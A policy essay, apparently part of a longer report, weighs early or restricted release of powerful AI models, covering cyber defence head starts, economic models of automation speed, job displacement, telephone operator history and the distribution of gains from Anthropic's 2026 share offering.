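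Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agent software originally written for authorised security testing, and ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers matter for any trusted-access scheme because they show there is a market for leaked accounts.

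The number of recorded flaws also rose sharply. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities by 9 November. If attackers exploited a steady share of recorded flaws, the number they exploited would rise proportionally.

However, on 3 November Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. The NCSC's later report of more attacks need not contradict this, because attackers can use the same few flaws against many more victims.

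The timing of the attacks doesn't show whether Glasswing helped. The delay may have protected people until September, when attackers could download GLM-5.3. Or it may have made no difference, and attacks rose because agent software became cheap and easy to use. To find out, we would need to know how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April.

The comparison is also difficult because, according to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. Finding unknown flaws would not have stopped these attacks, but installing old patches might have. A rise in recorded flaws also doesn't show that software became less safe, because defenders who search harder find and record more of them.

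Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, and VulnCheck treats this as evidence against the programme. But a successful head start would produce the same result, since attackers get less use from flaws that have already been repaired. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a similar observation about GLM-5.3, according to Blanco. By 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is mildly reassuring, although victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

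For a better test, researchers could run GLM-5.3 on similar programs, some that Glasswing partners had scanned and some that they had not, and count the serious flaws it found in each group. They would have to allow for the partners' larger security teams, which would have made their software safer even without the scans.

Meanwhile, stronger models create new races between attackers and defenders. On 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet. If they did, even a short head start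 would help them much more.

### Biology, persuasion and economic competition

Biological defences take much longer to build than software patches. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until that December. Manufacturers then had to produce doses, and health workers had to give them. A five-month head start would have ended before anyone outside a trial was protected.

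Some defenders against biological threats have quick, well-defined tasks. Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. With early access to a new model, they could learn which harmful designs their checks miss and update their software within weeks. But governments need to start work on vaccines, protective equipment and hospital capacity years before a dangerous model exists. They could also restrict only a model's dangerous biological abilities for much longer, which would deprive the public of less than withholding the whole model.

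The US review process covers only cyber abilities and does not organise such a head start. Theo Bearman, also of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in Rosen and O'Brien's collection that officials should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities. Otherwise they may learn about other dangers too late.

Persuasion has no obvious equivalent of a software patch. A social network could use early access to learn how to detect fake accounts, much as a software company could use it to find bugs. But two parties in an election both want to persuade voters, and each would claim to be defending the public against the other. Giving either of them a very persuasive model first would be unfair, and giving it to the government might be worse. Voters may also need to encounter persuasive AI before they learn to distrust it.

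In economic competition, the same company can be both defender and attacker. A law firm that gets a better model early may use it to keep its own clients and take a rival's. Even Glasswing has this problem, since two of its launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products that compete with those of firms that had to wait. In cybersecurity, the public may gain enough from faster repairs to justify the partners' advantage. Where there is nothing to repair, early access only helps some competitors beat others, and a government that wanted to treat them fairly would give them all access on the same day.

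## How the speed of adoption affects jobs and wages

A workforce usually takes much longer to adapt than software takes to repair. People retire, retrain and change careers at rates that a new AI model barely affects, so the number of layoffs depends on how quickly demand for their work falls, as well as how far.

Suppose an occupation employs one million people, 4% of them leave each year, and AI eventually halves the demand for their work. If demand falls by 4% a year, employers can leave vacancies unfilled. After about 17 years the occupation has 500,000 workers, and nobody has lost a job. If demand halves within two years, only about 78,000 people leave in that time, and employers lay off the other 422,000. The table assumes that employers stop hiring at once and make any layoffs at the end of the period.

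| Years in which demand halves | Jobs that disappear through ordinary departures | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78,000 | 422,000 |
| 5 | 185,000 | 315,000 |
| 10 | 335,000 | 165,000 |
| 17 | 500,000 | 0 |

The slow decline also closes the occupation to young people, which the table doesn't show. Without AI, employers would have hired 40,000 people a year to replace workers who left, or 680,000 over 17 years. In the slow decline they hire nobody. In the two-year decline they start hiring again in the third year, at 20,000 a year, which provides 300,000 openings by year 17. Newcomers would have to compete with laid-off workers for those openings, but a gradual decline still protects existing workers partly by keeping new ones out.

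Falling prices would reduce the number of jobs lost. If AI doubles what each worker produces, and customers respond to lower prices by buying 50% more, an occupation with one million workers would need 750,000 instead of 500,000. Ordinary departures could absorb the loss of 250,000 jobs in about seven years.

New kinds of work also appear, but they can take a long time to do so. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The first mass-market personal computers went on sale in 1977, but job titles added during the 1980s accounted for only 3.8% of work in 1990. Titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000. If AI follows a similar path, most of the new jobs will come too late for people who lose theirs in a two-year collapse. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds that, in the past,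 displaced workers who found new jobs did not fully recover their lost income.

### Economic models of the best speed

Whether a government should slow adoption depends on what it would lose by doing so. Four economic models compare those losses with the gains from delay, each with a different reason for delaying.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, treat each kind of job as an island that workers can leave only slowly. A technology that does some islands' work more cheaply lowers wages there and raises them elsewhere. Everybody may gain in the long run, but people on the affected islands have less to spend until they move. A temporary tax on the technology keeps their wages up in the meantime. The best tax rate at any moment, τ, is

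τ = Σₓ (ℓₓwₓ / *m*) × (χₓ/χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln wₓ / ∂ln *k*)

The sum covers every island *x*. The first term is the island's wage bill divided by total spending on the technology. The second is how much more an extra dollar is worth to the island's workers than to the average person. The third is the percentage by which their wage falls when use of the technology, *k*, rises by 1%. The tax is high while many people are stuck in badly paid work and falls to zero as they leave it.

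Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the automation of routine work in the United States, such as clerical and factory jobs. People who held these jobs in 1985 had 16% slower wage growth by 2007 than comparable workers. The model reproduces this gap when only 2.7% of affected workers move to a different kind of work each year. At that rate, the best tax is 7.5% to 10% for the first decade, and it removes the affected workers' losses entirely.

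However, Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slowing technological progress, even without the tax. A small tax deters only the least valuable uses of a technology and raises money that the government can hand out, whereas slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no money. Once the best tax is in place, faster progress always increases welfare. Faster progress can also increase welfare without a tax if workers change jobs quickly, if the people affected don't become much poorer than others, or if the technology improves slowly at first. Withholding an AI model is much more like slowing progress than taxing automation, so Lehr and Restrepo's economic model supports such a tax but gives little support to a ban on release.

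Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason to delay automation that would apply even if a government did not care about inequality. Displaced workers expect their incomes to recover once they find other work. Until then, they want to borrow more than lenders allow, so a dollar now is worth far more to them than a dollar later. Companies use the market interest rate to compare present and future income, so they automate sooner than these workers would choose.

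Suppose automation reduces income by $100 now and raises it by $130 in five years. At an interest rate of 4%, the later gain is worth about $107 today, so a company would automate. A worker who badly needs cash might discount the future at 15% a year, making the same gain worth only about $65.

In a version of the model fitted to the US economy, automation has a half-life of 16 years if the government does nothing. The best policy is a tax that lengthens the half-life to 22 years. It starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%.

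This reason for delay disappears if workers can borrow freely or change jobs immediately. It may already be weaker for AI than for industrial robots because, as Beraja and Zorzi point out, language AI tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily.

Both of these models assume that the technology is beneficial in the long run. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider one that may turn out to be very harmful, for instance by causing mass unemployment or spreading disinformation. If that happens, some industries will be unable to stop using it. With slightly simplified symbols, an industry should adopt the technology only when

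α*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *h*) − (α − δ)*N*/(ρ − *g*)]

*N* and *O* are the quality of the new and old technologies, which improve at rates *g* and *h*. α is how well the new technology suits the industry, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the immediate gain from adoption. On the right, μ is the believed chance that the technology is the harmful kind, λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The bracket is the long-term loss from being stuck with the technology, and δ measures the harm it does.

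Waiting is useful because the estimated probability that the technology can cause a disaster falls as long as none occurs. In the paper's example, a technology that can cause a disaster does so at a rate of 5% a year, so an initial estimate of 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. The example also assumes that half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and that the harm ranges from one to five times an industry's output.

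If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the condition implies that the first industries adopt it after about 18 years and all have adopted it after a little over 40. If it improves 1.8 points faster, the first industries adopt it after nine years, but the last ones wait almost 60. Faster improvement increases the damage the technology could eventually do, so the most exposed industries should wait longer.

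When the harms of a rapidly improving technology are smaller than its benefits, industries should adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. Even when delay is justified, a government can keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries and let the others choose whether to adopt it, instead of withholding it from everyone.

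Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger equally quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, as supporters of gradual release believe, they would learn very little under a complete ban. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that it might then be worth letting a few industries experiment first.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as AI that can do every task people can, and study what happens to wages on the way there. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and *L* the amount of labour. Labour stays scarce, and wages stay above the return on capital, as long as

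*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ)

With equal amounts of capital and labour, workers lose this advantage when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, they keep it until machines can do 91%. Wages therefore depend on how quickly automation crowds people into fewer tasks compared with how quickly investment makes the remaining human work more valuable.

In one version of the model, people always have some tasks left, and machines take over a fixed percentage of them each year. With the paper's values for saving and productivity, wages eventually grow at these rates:

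| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages have collapsed |

The high growth rates come from a very simplified model of the economy and are not forecasts, but the pattern is more informative. Up to 9% a year, faster automation raises wage growth because it puts plentiful capital to better use, so slowing it would hurt workers. Above 9%, investment can't keep up with automation, so slowing automation helps workers. Korinek and Suh also find that wages benefit if AI automates research and makes the whole economy more productive.

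In one simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up. Slower automation might avoid the collapse. But if machines eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save, and slower automation only delays it. People's incomes would then depend mostly on who owned the machines or how the government shared the proceeds.

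### What happened to telephone operators

All of these results depend on how easily people find other work, and the automation of American telephone exchanges is unusually good evidence of this. In the early 1900s, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network.

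In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that switched at different times to measure the effect on young women's employment. They also linked census records to follow women who were already operators when their city switched.

The operators who already had jobs suffered most. Feigenbaum and Gross found that ten years later, these operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working. Although most operator jobs had gone, young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to be employed as earlier cohorts, because clerical and service work grew, including some new kinds of job. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a summary of the research, notes that people at the time had feared such opportunities were "gone and never coming back".

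The loss of job openings did less harm than the shrinking occupation might suggest, because young women could choose other work before spending years as operators. Experienced operators, by contrast, had skills that few other employers needed.

AT&T took decades to mechanise its network, but each city experienced the change suddenly, which makes the study informative about speed. National employment changes for many reasons over 20 years, including the Great Depression in this period. But a sudden local change causes a break in the employment data at a known date, and the cities that had not yet switched show roughly what would have happened without it.

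The same feature limits what the study implies about AI. When a city lost its operator jobs, only one occupation was disappearing, and most of the national economy had not changed. An AI model can reach every city on the same day and affect many occupations at once, including clerical work, which took in many of the young women who would once have become operators. The study is good evidence that a local economy can absorb the sudden loss of one occupation, but it can't show whether a whole country could absorb the loss of many.

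### Is AI spreading slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor think a sudden national shock is unlikely, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, since owners had to rearrange production lines built around a central steam engine. Regulation causes further delay in fields such as medicine. Where mistakes are dangerous, people also want to see a system work reliably in practice before they trust it, and high test scores are not enough.

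The evidence up to late 2026 supports only part of this argument. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, cites research showing that workplaces have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers. An employee can start using a chatbot without waiting for the employer to redesign anything.

But widespread use has not yet transformed most work. Levy Yeyati cites an estimate from the same research, based on workers' reported hours, of a 1.4% gain in labour productivity. A study of French firms found that those adopting AI increased employment on average, although the effect depended on how they used it. These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that use spreads well before organisations change.

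Some companies have moved much faster. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) reports that Jack Dorsey's company Block announced it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people. If 4% of staff left each year, ordinary departures would take more than 12 years to shrink a company that much. Companies sometimes blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway, so one announcement is weaker evidence than the French data. Still, national averages can hide sudden local losses, as they could in the 1920s for a single city.

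Even if AI has affected jobs slowly so far, its effects could speed up later. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes an economy in which AI improves steadily and companies at first replace some of their workers gradually. Later, a small further improvement can let companies staffed only by machines drive those staffed only by people out of business, causing unemployment to jump.

Wages may give little warning before they fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%.

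The limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe probably also vary between industries. A hospital faces all of them, while a software company can often reorganise without a regulator's approval and can correct many mistakes after they happen. Adoption could therefore be slow across the economy as a whole but very fast in a few white-collar occupations.

### Would withholding a model save jobs?

Levy Yeyati isolates the effect of speed by comparing two transitions that both end with 35% of all work automated. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slow transition and 4.4 years in the fast one. Displaced workers need retraining or other help to find new jobs, but only a limited number can get it each year. When too many need it at once, the wait gets longer and some give up.

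At its peak, the slow transition displaces 2.6% of the workforce a year, as many as the system can handle, while the fast one displaces almost 9%. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% in the slow transition to 26% in the fast one. Each person displaced at the peak also delays everyone else in the queue, and even in the slow transition that delay costs the others a total of 1.29 years of average earnings.

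The fast transition brings the benefits of automation sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that these earlier benefits make up for the extra harm if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or by at least 12.0% if free time has no value for people who stop working. The paper derives possible gains of 4.1% and 9.4% from OECD estimates, so on current evidence either speed could be better.

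A restriction on release would help displaced workers in this model only if it spread adoption over more years. Delaying equally rapid adoption would leave the queue just as long. In the shrinking occupation, a five-year ban followed by a two-year collapse would still lead to about 422,000 layoffs, unless employers had begun to shrink their workforce during the ban, which they would have little reason to do while they still needed the workers. The overhang could even make adoption faster when the ban ended.

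Advance notice would reduce the damage, because many students would train for something else and employers could fill vacancies with people close to retirement or on fixed-term contracts.

Lehr and Restrepo consider a similar case, in which a technology already exists but a government barrier keeps people from using it. The best policy may be to lower the barrier part of the way at once and the rest gradually, or to announce the change in advance. They apply this to Colombia, which cut its tariffs sharply within two years, starting in 1990. In their model, the best policy would have left tariffs at a quarter of their original level after ten years. For AI, the equivalent would be to release withheld models one at a time, or to let some industries use them before others.

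The American restrictions of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, far too short to affect employment noticeably. A longer ban on new models would also have little effect at first. Employers could still use the models already on sale, which most organisations have not finished adapting to. They would also have open-weight models that are only months behind the best. Jobs that those models can do would continue to disappear. A ban would mainly protect jobs that only a much better model could do, and only until a rival released such a model.

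Delaying adoption also causes losses. If a technology would eventually raise output by 5% in an economy that produces $10 trillion a year, delaying its entire adoption by a year costs about $500 billion, ignoring growth and discounting. Consumers would lose some of that through higher prices. Other losses are permanent, since a medicine that arrives a year late can't help patients who died that year. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation on the way to AGI could help workers considerably, but the economy would give up a growing share of its output.

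Direct payments might help displaced workers at a lower cost than a delay. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that about $20,000 for the average displaced worker would help as much as their tax on automation. For 10 million people that would be $200 billion, less than half the cost of the one-year delay in the example. The payment would not fully compensate someone who had lost a career, and it would be difficult to identify the people who should receive it. Lehr and Restrepo cite evidence that payments from an American programme for workers displaced by trade rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income that workers lost.

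A government that imposed a delay could use it to expand retraining. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling the number of people the retraining system can handle lowers the productivity gain needed to justify the fast transition; the required gain falls from 7.2% to 3.4%. That is below even the lower OECD-based figure, so rapid adoption could be the better choice if there were enough retraining places for displaced workers.

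## Whether early holders of powerful AI would keep the gains

Retraining and direct payments can help workers who lose their jobs to AI, but they don't give those workers a share in the machines that replaced them. The people who own those machines or use them to win customers could get further ahead every year as AI improves.

These early holders are owners, users or both. Owners have shares in AI companies, or own the chips, data centres and other capital that AI makes more valuable. Early users can use a new capability before their competitors. Google is both, since it owns part of Anthropic and was among the first partners to use Mythos Preview. But the interests of owners and early users often conflict, because owners usually gain when an AI company sells to everyone, while early users gain most when their competitors can't buy.

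The argument that early holders would keep the gains has four premises:

1. They earn unusually high returns.
2. Rivals cannot quickly compete those returns away.
3. They can reinvest the returns at similarly high rates.
4. Governments do not redistribute them.

The third premise fits owners better than users. A shareholder can reinvest gains by buying more shares, but a law firm that doubles its profit through early access to a model can't double it again just by reinvesting the money, because it would also need twice as many clients.

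### How long the advantage has to last

Suppose early holders own 5% of all wealth and earn 15% a year on it. Everyone else earns 5%, and both groups reinvest everything. After *t* years, the early holders' share of all wealth is

5 × 1.15ᵗ / (5 × 1.15ᵗ + 95 × 1.05ᵗ)

The table sets total wealth at the start to 100.

| Years | Early holders' wealth | Everyone else's wealth | Early holders' share |
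|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 2 | 7 | 105 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 155 | 11.6% |
| 20 | 82 | 252 | 25% |
| 30 | 331 | 411 | 45% |

If the advantage ends after two years and everyone then earns 5%, the early holders' share stays at 5.9%, but if it lasts 30 years, they own almost half of everything. How long the advantage lasts therefore matters more than whether it exists. A short advantage could have a large effect only if it were enormous. To reach 11.6% in two years, early holders would have to earn about 65% a year.

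Everyone else's wealth more than quadruples over the 30 years, so early holders do not get rich by making others poorer. Some people would be content with that, but others worry that a group with nearly half of all wealth could outbid everyone else for scarce things such as land, or buy political influence.

Early holders may also spend their returns. If they spent two-thirds each year, their wealth would grow at 5%, like everyone else's, and their share would not rise.

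### If capital replaces labour

The example leaves out wages, which are most people's main income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ask what would happen to inequality if machines could do all the work.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so as the rich bought more equipment, each extra piece earned less and workers became more valuable. Capital's share of income in developed countries has therefore mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

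Robots that need no workers would remove this limit. Owners could keep adding machines without driving down the return on each, and their share of all income would rise towards 100%. Income would then be as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorer half own 1%.

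The gap would then widen for the same reason as in the compounding example. Rich investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that small savers can't, and private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel expect that, without strong redistribution, nearly everything would end up with those who were richest when machines replaced labour, or their heirs, and particularly those who saved most. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing equipment for workers who have too little of it.

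The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people, or investors to keep adding machines forever. Investors will add a machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and that investors might want another 3%. A new machine would then have to earn 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that, the capital stock would stop growing, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

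Albrecht's point about obsolescence also weakens the case that early owners of chips would stay ahead. Chips that lose 30% of their value each year keep only 17% of it after five years, so their owner has to keep buying new ones at the price everyone else pays.

Owners of hardware may still do better than owners of AI companies. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe output *Y* as

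*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

*K* is physical capital, including computers and robots, and *G* is the thinking that directs it, which can come from people (*H*) or from *AI*. Once AI can do all the thinking, software is plentiful because anyone who controls it can copy it onto any available hardware. Hardware is then the scarce input, so its share of income rises towards 100% while the shares of human thinking and AI software fall towards zero. AI companies might make enormous profits during the transition but much smaller ones afterwards.

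Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but rejects several premises they leave unstated. These include the assumptions that people, not AI systems, will keep owning most capital, and that governments will respect property rights however large the fortunes become. If either assumption is wrong, buying AI shares early would not secure anyone's position for generations. This objection is strong against forecasts about distant heirs but matters much less for the next ten years, when ordinary property law will probably still apply.

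### Competition, falling prices and the cost of staying ahead

Competition usually turns an early user's gain into lower prices. Suppose a manufacturer sells one million pumps a year at $100 each and spends $90 making each one. AI cuts that cost to $72. While rivals lack the AI, the manufacturer can keep its price and earn an extra $18 million a year. Once rivals have it too, they undercut one another until the price falls to about $82, and customers save the $18 million instead.

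This manufacturer would earn an extra $9 million from a six-month head start and $90 million from a five-year one, perhaps enough to buy a rival. Since open-weight models are only months behind the best, most early users today are closer to the six-month case. Some could still keep an advantage after their rivals catch up, for instance by signing long contracts or patenting what the model helped them invent.

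The second premise fails for most users, but it might still hold for the owners of an AI company that keeps releasing better models. Staying ahead is expensive, though, and much of the money goes to others. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Anthropic has committed at least $121 billion to Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, however much computing it uses. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, and the providers keep a fee.

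Trammell and Patel themselves cite historical research showing that the developers of a new technology usually keep little of the profit it creates. Railway owners, for example, gained less than the people who bought and sold the goods that railways carried. This is good evidence against AI companies keeping most of the gains. It is weaker evidence about a world without paid work, because railways made workers more productive and raised their wages. As Mowshowitz points out, falling prices can't help someone with neither wages nor capital.

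### Who gained from Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, or about $93.5 billion including the extra shares bought by the banks running the sale. The offering shows who owned an AI company during its fastest growth.

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%. Together, their stakes were worth about $308 billion at the offer price. They had invested about $51 billion, so their gain on paper was roughly $260 billion. Neither can vote its shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) put the seven founders' combined stake at 12.6%. In October, Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) had estimated roughly 10%, using a larger share count that included shares the company might issue later.

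Anthropic's employees also made large gains from its IPO. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that they held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion shares' worth of other awards. At $83 a share, these were worth nearly $250 billion. By one estimate, nearly all of the roughly 5,300 staff became millionaires, and about 600 early employees gained more than $100 million each.

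Private investors in Anthropic had earned far more than the 15% a year in the compounding example. In March 2025 they bought in at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The day after its IPO, the company was worth around $1.1 trillion, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is about 18 times as much after 20 months, though the gain per share was smaller because Anthropic had issued many new shares since then. The investment firm Iconiq had put in more than $6 billion since 2025 and held a stake worth more than $26 billion.

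The public could buy shares only after most of that growth. Someone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost about 24% by the next afternoon, when the shares fell to $85. Two days of trading are weak evidence about long-term returns, but they show that owning part of a leading AI company doesn't guarantee a profit. The share price also depends on expected future profits, so if rivals take Anthropic's customers, much of the early owners' paper wealth will disappear before they can reinvest it.

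Many ordinary people own a little of Anthropic through Amazon and Google, which are in most pension funds. As a rough estimate, suppose American households owned all of the two companies' shares, in the proportions Trammell and Patel report. The richest 1% of households would then receive about $140 billion of the $260 billion gain, or more than $100,000 per household. The poorer half would receive $2.6 billion, or about $40 per household.

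The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The pledges are voluntary and not legally binding, according to the company filing cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Each founder has about $20 billion and would keep roughly $4 billion after fulfilling the pledge. The October filing showed that Dario Amodei had moved 4.6 million of 245 million shares, about 2%, into charitable funds, but until the offering charities had no public market in which to sell the shares.

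In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. One possible use of the fund is direct payments to groups of people whose jobs AI has disrupted. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that the fund, the founders' pledges and a matching scheme for employees would together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good.

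At the offer price, the fund's 847 million shares were worth about $70 billion. That is very large for a charity but comes to only about $200 per American, or less than $9 per person worldwide. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee it or receive its money. These promises could do a lot of good, but the people who made the gains would still decide who shares in them.

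### Heavy users and everyone else

Being able to buy a powerful model does not make someone an early user in any useful sense. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, published in summer 2026, contrasts people who use AI to build software and run long research projects with most Americans, who know it as a better search engine. Nearly half of American adults used chatbots, most often to look up information. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, but a little over 50 million, roughly one in 18, paid for it. Even fewer used agents to write software.

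These figures cover use and payment, which are poor measures of how much people benefit. A free user may get medical advice that prevents a serious illness, while a subscriber may mostly make pictures for fun. Still, the figures suggest that making a model available won't by itself spread its benefits evenly, since heavy users also have hundreds of hours of practice. That practice could give them a lasting advantage, although products that are easier to use might make much of it unnecessary.

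Axios compares the AI divide to the early spread of electricity. By 1930, nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity but only about 10% of farms did, and it took years of federal loans to connect the rest. Extending access to AI should be cheaper because it doesn't require a new power line to each farm, but teaching people what to do with it may be harder.

If a government restricts a model, users without approval can't buy it, so they can't catch up through practice or spending. The manufacturer with a six-month lead would keep its extra $18 million a year for as long as the restriction kept its rivals from using the model. Withholding a model from the public can therefore increase the inequality among users that some people hope it will prevent.

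The company that built the model would usually earn less if a government restricted access to it. Suppose the company could sell access to 10,000 businesses for $100,000 a year each, or $1 billion in total, but the government allows only 20 customers, each in a different industry. At the old price, the company's revenue would fall to $2 million a year, and the customers would keep nearly all of their gains. If each customer gained $18 million a year from being the only business in its industry with the model, the company could charge up to that amount, but it would still collect no more than $360 million a year.

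This result reverses if exclusive access is valuable enough. If each approved customer gained $100 million a year, the developer could charge them up to $2 billion in total, twice what it would earn from selling to everyone. It would then have a reason to support the restriction. A company barred from selling a model could also use it itself to design drugs or trade shares, which would make it the early user as well as the owner.

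The US restrictions of 2026 were too short to show which effect is larger. Before them, Anthropic had offered its partners free use of Mythos Preview instead of selling early access as a luxury product. If restrictions lasted years, companies would have much more reason to charge for exclusive access, and approved customers would have much more time to turn a head start into a permanent lead.

### Ways of sharing the gains

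A government could try to prevent inequality by stopping automation, but in one version of the economic model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a tax that eliminates automation reduces total consumption by 15% and the capital stock by 39%. The paper also finds that automation can raise total consumption while low-skilled people with little wealth consume less, unless they receive transfers or own some of the capital. Both results support sharing the gains rather than withholding the technology.

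The main proposals reach different early holders.

| Proposal | Whose gains it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Owners of AI companies that sign and make extraordinary profits | Chip owners, early users and merely large profits |
| Public wealth fund | Owners of whatever companies the fund holds | Companies outside the fund |
| Capital tax | Owners of all taxed capital, including successful early users | Capital that moves abroad or that nobody builds |
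| Wider share ownership | Owners, by letting small savers join them | People with nothing to invest |
| Wider access | Early users, by ending their head start | Owners, who may even earn more |

Researchers at Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits that were enormous compared with the world economy. Suppose a company promises 20% of its profits above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profit would give away $160 billion, while one with $1 trillion would give nothing. Such a promise is easier to get before anyone has the money, when companies may agree because they don't expect to earn so much. It would achieve little if the company could later cancel it, or if the profits went to chipmakers instead.

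A public wealth fund would own shares on everybody's behalf. Growiec and colleagues call the broader idea universal basic capital, in which each person has a right to part of the income from capital but cannot sell that right. If people could sell, poor people would probably sell to rich ones and ownership would become concentrated again. Universal basic capital is the only policy they compare that directly changes who owns capital.

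A stake can be worth much more than a payment, as the compounding example shows. Suppose early holders hand over a fifth of what they own at the start, which is 1% of all wealth. If a public fund keeps it invested at 15% a year, the fund owns almost 9% of all wealth after 30 years. If the government instead hands it out in cash and the recipients save it at 5% a year, their share falls to about 0.6%. But the fund would also bear the losses if the early holders' companies failed.

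Trammell and Patel prefer a steep worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. Even a flat tax would slow the divergence. If governments took 30% of everyone's returns and spent the money, early holders in the compounding example would own 27% of wealth after 30 years instead of 45%.

Governments could instead pay the money out equally. Where all income comes from capital, a person's income after a tax at rate τ is

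(1 − τ) × own return + τ × average return

At a 30% rate, someone with no capital would get 30% of the average income, and someone with 100 times the average would fall to about 70 times. The same people would still own the capital and could lobby to keep the payments small.

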